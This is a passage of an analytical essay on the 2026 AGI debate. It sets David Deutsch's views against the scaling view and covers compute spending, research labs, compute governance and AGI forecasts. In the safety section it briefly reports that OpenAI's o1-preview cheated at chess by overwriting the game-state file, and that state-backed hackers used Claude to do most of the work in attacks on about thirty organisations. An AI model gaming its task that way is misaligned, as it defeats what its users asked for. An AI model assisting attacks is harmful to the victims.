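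On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. They include a result on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. At 40 hours per manuscript, one person would need about fourteen working years to read them all, so machines will probably have checked most of these results long before people understand them.

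### Enzymes and machine learning

Outside mathematics, usually no program can check whether an answer is correct. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, people had found and chosen the problem, and Claude may have had much of the answer before it started. "Helped" might still be accurate, because a collaborator can contribute a good deal by combining other people's findings. An outsider would have to see what the group told Claude, and when, to judge how much was new. Every test of this sort faces the same difficulty, because a date limit on the training text doesn't exclude unpublished results that scientists type into the model afterwards. Biologists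 will have to confirm the enzyme's behaviour in the laboratory regardless of who deserves credit.

Kirgis and colleagues reported a cleaner experiment in July 2026 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the agents' work on both questions. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

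This supports Deutsch better than any of the mathematical results do. The agents could write and run the code, but they failed at the part nobody had an automatic test for. But the trial had only two questions, and the judges had already answered both in their own way, which may have made the judges hard to please. People also reject most papers by other people. A similar trial with twenty questions, and judges who didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each paper, would be much more informative.

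### Whether the criterion keeps moving

Critics of AI have a history of naming something that only a real mind could do, then losing interest once a machine does it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Eighteen years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but it could only play chess. The same pattern followed with Go, conversation and olympiad problems. Supporters of scaling see it again in 2026, when a machine settled a question that had been open for about ninety years and sceptics complained that the proof was hard to read.

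Deutsch has a good defence against the simplest version of this charge. In his 2012 essay he asked for a new explanation, with dark matter as his example, and he still does. He never offered chess or conversation as the criterion. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" among the points of his Cambridge talk, which he gave well before any of these results. His opponents' criteria are not fixed. Windows Central mentions an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that defined AGI as a system that could earn up to $100 billion in profit.

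The charge is more serious when it is about how people apply the criterion. "A new explanation" is vague enough for a determined sceptic to deny that any machine has produced one. The sceptic can say that the ideas in an intelligible result were already in the training text, and that a result nobody can understand explains nothing. Mathematicians judge one another's work by the same loose standard and mostly agree, so the standard isn't meaningless. But sceptics should say what result they would accept before they know which machine has produced it.

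Nobody can plausibly call the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture a repetition of text that people had written, since the conjecture had stood for eighty years and most experts believed it. But people posed the problems in all the mathematical cases, and Deutsch's argument about dark matter was always weakest in mathematics, where a machine can check a proof. If a machine found a puzzle in physics that physicists had overlooked, and explained it to their satisfaction, that would be far stronger evidence that machines can create new knowledge than many more theorems would be.

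Deutsch's answer in Berlin has implications he may not have noticed. He expects the sign of AGI to be a publication that explains general intelligence, but Altman's GPT-8 is a larger and better-trained language model that happens to find quantum gravity, with no such publication. If Deutsch would accept it as an AGI, he accepts that developers might make one without understanding creativity, and that a machine could prove him wrong.

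## 2026: research priorities and forecasts under each view

The companies that build large language models are investing in computing power before anyone knows whether Deutsch is right. The scaling view implies buying chips, building data centres and finding electricity for them, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are doing all three. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a regular count of capital spending, reports that the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies' spending forecasts for the whole year have risen since January.

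| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These totals overstate how much companies are spending to pursue AGI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and many of the new computers will run models for customers rather than train new ones. A company with enough paying customers would buy those computers even if it had no opinion about AGI.

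The companies are also running out of spare cash. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report with a slightly narrower count, says that they invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of the year and took in $498 billion from their operations. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America estimates that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' own cash would cover. If that estimate covers the same four companies, spending would grow by about 59 per cent. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring it to nearly $3 trillion in 2029, around 9 per cent of American GDP. A forecaster who extends the past growth of compute to 2030 must therefore assume generous lending, much cheaper chips,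 or both.

OpenAI rents most of its computers, so its planned spending overlaps with these figures and should not be added to them. In February it told investors to expect a compute bill of around $600 billion by 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported the higher figure of $750 billion in July, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found $856 billion in a presentation from the same month. Shilov (2026), in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, reports that the company expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in through 2030. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the expected shortfall at $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year, with revenue tripling to $105 billion in 2027. All these figures come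 from plans or unnamed insiders, and the compute plan rose by 43 per cent between February and July.

### Memory and power

Companies cannot buy capacity that has not been built yet. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power.

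Memory chips are scarce because a network has to read all its active parameters from memory to write each token, a demand that a count of FLOP leaves out. A network with 100 billion active parameters, at 16 bits each, must read 200 gigabytes per token. If its memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, it can write at most 40 tokens a second for one user, however fast its processors are. The network can use each reading for many users at once, but every user's conversation takes up memory too. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips use, said in October 2025 that it had already sold everything it would make in 2026, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

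Electricity for AI is more a local problem than a global one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away* that data centres use about 2 per cent of the world's electricity and that AI accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of that. By those figures, AI uses 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the world's electricity. But a developer needs a great deal of power in one place. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, as much as some 750,000 American homes use on average. Power lines and gas turbines for such a site can take longer to get than the chips.

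Russell thinks the spending is a bubble that will burst unless several breakthroughs come, because existing technology can't earn the returns investors expect. He is right that the returns have to be large. To recover $730 billion over five years, the companies need an extra $146 billion a year before they make any profit, and they are spending a similar sum or more every year. But they could earn that money without AGI, by selling enough AI for routine work. A crash would slow the growth of compute, which would delay AGI on the scaling view, but it wouldn't show that an idea is missing.

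### What the insight side is spending

Several researchers who think current methods lack something have raised money to look for it. Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build networks that learn how the physical world behaves. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by April 2025. It sells no products, so that its researchers can concentrate on finding a better way for machines to learn. Richard Sutton works with Keen Technologies, which the games programmer John Carmack started with $20 million in 2022.

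François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a smaller laboratory, Ndea, in January 2025. They want a system to learn from a few examples by writing a short program that accounts for them. There are too many possible programs to try them all, so a neural network suggests which ones to try first. This combines a known kind of learning with a known kind of search, and Chollet is betting that the combination will learn from far less data than language models do.

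The four large companies together spend about $2 billion a day on capital goods, which gives a rough idea of the difference in size.

| Sum | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026 | $45 billion | 22 days |
| Safe Superintelligence, raised by April 2025 | $3 billion | 36 hours |
| AMI Labs, raised in March 2026 | $1 billion | 12 hours |
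| Keen Technologies, raised in 2022 | $20 million | 14 minutes |

The gap in research is smaller than the comparison suggests. Sutskever argues that large companies use most of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so a small company with one aim is not as far behind as it looks. The large companies also look for new ideas. Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January that Google DeepMind could pursue both scaling and new ideas "with maximum force", and he named continual learning and better memory among the breakthroughs that might be needed.

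No large laboratory has publicly adopted Deutsch's programme, which begins with philosophy and gives up testable objectives. Individuals such as Dennis Hackethal work on it, and the work requires little more than their time. Employing a thousand philosophers at $150,000 a year would cost $1.5 billion over a decade, about what the four companies spend in 18 hours. But an investor would have no way to measure their progress, and Deutsch thinks trying to measure it might do harm. Ben Goertzel would prefer to see funding go to people who build systems.

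Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, working outside Deutsch's circle, ran the nearest thing to an experiment on giving up objectives. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze. When they rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, evolution kept producing robots that drove into dead ends beside it, and only 3 of 40 runs on the harder maze produced one that reached the exit. When they rewarded robots only for finishing somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs did. Deutsch's followers can fairly cite this as a case where aiming at the goal was the wrong way to reach it. But the researchers still chose the measure of novelty, which a computer applied automatically, and most new things in a space as large as that of all ideas are worthless.

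A funder who can't decide between the two views has good reason to put a larger share of its money into new methods than the big companies do. One per cent of those companies' 2026 capital spending, about $7 billion, would more than double the sums that these small laboratories raised, while the same amount spent on compute would add almost nothing to what compute can already do.

### Raising an AGI

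Deutsch compares AGI safety research today to starship safety research. He told Walker that the safety of existing AI is a different and "much more boring" subject. For example, the public has to decide whether driverless cars should kill ten or a hundred times fewer people than ordinary cars, and then engineers can build to that standard.

This works when engineers can say in advance what counts as a failure, which is harder with a general-purpose model. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky behaviour in AI, told language models to win a game of chess against the program Stockfish. In more than a third of its games, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat, for instance by overwriting the file that recorded the position. It could do this because a language model, unlike an ordinary chess program, isn't limited to choosing chess moves. Nobody would call the cheating creative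 in Deutsch's sense, but the model's makers still needed to worry about it.

Deutsch wants different preparations for a real AGI. He told Walker that creating one without giving it the means to join society as a person would be a crime against both the AGI and humanity. He said people about to make one should change their laws, including education laws, so that it doesn't grow up to be an enemy of civilisation. He bases his confidence on how well open societies already do this with children. At most one child in 100 million or so, he said, becomes a serious danger to society.

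That record may not carry over, because children grow up separately and their failures are mostly independent. If a company ran a million copies of one badly raised AGI, all of them would start with the same faults. Deutsch argues that copying is expensive for an AGI, because it must share its possessions with the copy, including the computer it runs on. He also argues that courts could fine a criminal AGI, and could treat a backup made to dodge punishment as they treat a gangster who sends others to commit his crimes. These rules are sensible for an AGI that pays its own way, but they would restrain one much less if a company or a government paid for its hardware.

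Deutsch also calls it a fallacy that AGIs are especially dangerous because they can run on ever faster machines. He argues that people will use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. That may be true in principle, but companies can already rent more processors, and no technology yet lets a person think a hundred times faster. Reuben Adams found Deutsch's position puzzling enough to interview him about it at length in February 2026. Audible's *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* describes that position as the belief that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans.

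Deutsch's ethics are more urgent for someone who rejects his view of language models. If training might produce a person by accident, developers could already be mistreating one, and they would have no theory with which to recognize it. In August 2025, Anthropic took a small precaution by letting some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, while saying it was very unsure whether they have any moral status. Deutsch would consider this pointless for a language model, since he holds that an AI that isn't an AGI can't suffer from humiliating tasks.

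### Harm and good without AGI

People who accept all of Deutsch's philosophy still have to deal with systems that fall short of his definition of AGI. His claim that most economic value comes from new ideas may be true of growth over a century, but in their daily work most people apply ideas that somebody else had. A nurse, for example, can protect a child with a vaccine that someone else invented.

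Crime is similar. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attacks mostly used standard tools and succeeded in only a few cases. Claude let the attackers work faster and at a larger scale, but the attacks didn't require any new explanations.

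AlphaFold is the best example of great work by a system with a fixed objective. Mint recounts that DeepMind trained it to predict the shapes of proteins, applied it to nearly all known proteins, more than 200 million, and released the predictions free to scientists. AlphaFold does not explain why a protein folds as it does, so Deutsch would not call its output explanatory knowledge. It has saved biologists a great deal of work, and Hassabis and John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for it.

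Deutsch welcomes such uses, and told Walker that the better AI gets, the more he likes it. The examples count against his narrower suggestion that, apart from the disagreement over AGI, AI raises only ordinary safety questions for now, because a system that can attack thirty organisations in one campaign may need unusual precautions even if it will never be a person.

### Chips as a lever

Governments can regulate large-scale computing more easily than most parts of AI. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that officials can also count chips and deny them to particular buyers, which they can't do with a published algorithm.

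Several laws already use compute in this way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. American export rules forbid companies to sell or ship the most advanced chips to Chinese firms, but LaC News24 notes that the rules don't stop those firms from using the chips remotely.

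Fixed thresholds get weaker as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today, and better methods cut the amount threefold every year. Four years from now it takes

10²⁶ / 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which a hundred chips running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would finish in under a year. A law can lower its threshold, but it then covers many more developers, most of them harmless. Even on the scaling view, compute gives governments a few years of influence over each ability, mostly over the first developers to reach it.

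If only an idea is missing, controls on data centres would be much less effective. Governments can't require a licence to think about philosophy, and if Steven Byrnes is right about the hardware, the resulting program could run on a consumer gaming card. The controls would not prevent the discovery, but they could limit how many copies anybody ran in the following months, and so reduce the effects of a hardware overhang. If AGI needs both a new idea and vast compute, as Hassabis has suggested, controls would remain mostly effective, because the discoverer would need the help of a data centre's owner.

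Deutsch is inclined to oppose halting research. When Patel asked about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, Deutsch said he wouldn't stop them to keep people from learning something. He treated the matter as one of scheduling, and said it might be reasonable to work on laboratory security first. He accepted that a temporary halt could be justified in principle but was suspicious of making every laboratory stop until it met some criterion. Applied to AI, this view would favour research into containing and monitoring powerful systems before developers train the next ones. A supporter of scaling could agree with that without sharing Deutsch's other views.

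### Forecasts made in 2026

Current forecasts of AGI differ by centuries, partly because their authors are using different kinds of evidence.

Few published forecasts now rest on compute alone. The closest is Tom Davidson's 2023 model with Epoch AI's newer inputs, which gives a median of 2030, assuming known methods are enough.

The AI Futures Project relies heavily on a measured trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task would take a skilled person if a model completes it half the time. In March 2026 the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos was at least 16 hours. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes

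log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7 doublings

At 4.25 months each, that takes about two and a half years and ends around September 2028. At the seven-month pace of 2019 to 2025, it ends in the spring of 2030. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its tasks come mostly from software and have answers that a program can check, so extending the trend to all cognitive work assumes that AI will improve as quickly at work that a program can't check.

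In July 2026, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. To count as general, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, answer questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car from instructions. These tasks suit a forecasting question because people can agree on whether a system has done them, but none requires the system to create a new explanation. A delay in robotics alone could also push back the date.

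In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a harder target, an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, their median year is 2050, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 2047. The experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). The institute warned that, judging by recent test results, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

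Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist rather than the head of DeepMind, told Mint in October that he expects AGI within two to three years, and that earlier in the year he had thought it three to five years away. He means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, which should include the creativity that Deutsch asks for. His earlier range, counted from January, ran from early 2029 to early 2031. The new one runs from late 2028 to late 2029, so the earliest date moved by only a few months and the latest by more than a year. If he still thinks, as he did in January, that AGI probably needs another breakthrough or two, his forecast depends on predicting when somebody will make a discovery, which Popper and Deutsch say nobody can know.

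| Forecast | Date | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model with newer inputs | 2030 (median) | Compute |
| METR's trend at the AI Futures Project's pace, to year-long tasks | About September 2028 | Measured trend |
| Hassabis | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Judgement |
| Metaculus, first general AI | October 2032 | Judgement of many volunteers |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Judgement of a panel |
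| Rodney Brooks | In about 300 years | Judgement |

Brooks's figure comes from t3n's *AGI ist bis 2030 erreicht* (2026). He and Hassabis both know the field well and have seen much the same systems, so the evidence they share can't explain why their forecasts differ.

### Weighing the two views

Someone who finds both views plausible can combine them. Let w be the probability that refining and enlarging known methods is enough for AGI in the forecasters' sense. Let C be the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if it is enough, and N the chance if it isn't. Then

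P = w × C + (1 − w) × N

Davidson's updated model gives C = 50 per cent. For N, one can use the rate implied by 70 years without success since 1956. Over the next four years this gives 4 / (70 + 4), or 5.4 per cent. With equal weights,

P = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5.4% ≈ 28%

The table also gives results for a lower and a higher compute-based forecast.

| Weight on known methods (w) | C = 25% | C = 50% | C = 80% |
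|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 10% | 17% | 24% |
| 50% | 15% | 28% | 43% |
| 75% | 20% | 39% | 61% |
| 90% | 23% | 46% | 73% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 80% |

In the middle column, every ten points of weight move the answer by about 4.5 points, so two people who agree on every number about chips and spending can still give answers of 10 and 46 per cent if they weight the views differently. The choice of N hardly matters. Davidson's more cautious formula for past failures gives an N of about 1 per cent instead of 5.4, which lowers the equal-weights answer only from 28 to 26 per cent.

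For those who accept such probabilities, as Deutsch does not, the calculation also gives a rule for learning from failure. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, someone who started with w at 50 per cent should lower it to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.946) ≈ 35%

Someone who started out 90 per cent confident that known methods are enough should drop only to 83 per cent after four years without AGI. Those four years would not settle the dispute, so other observations matter more. An observation that is three times as likely if known methods are enough should raise a confidence of 50 per cent to 75, and the forecast from 28 per cent to 39.

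These observations should raise the weight on known methods:

- Larger models of the present kind improve as fast on work that only people can judge, such as open-ended research, as on work that a program can check.
- Models learn a new job over months, as an employee does, after routine engineering and no new principle.
- An existing kind of model finds a problem that specialists had missed, and they adopt its explanation.

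These should lower it:

- Compute keeps growing as planned for two or three years, but progress on work without automatic checks stops.
- A small laboratory matches the largest models with a hundredth of their training compute, using a method that doesn't resemble theirs.
- Companies find that models which do well on tests still can't be left alone with ordinary jobs, and more training doesn't help.

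Some news should change C or N rather than w. A credit crunch or a shortage of memory chips lowers C without changing w. A convincing published theory of how creativity works, the sign Deutsch is waiting for, would make N far too low, because N is a rate based on 70 years of failure and would no longer apply once the field had that theory. Another record on an automatically marked test should change w very little, since both sides already expect it.
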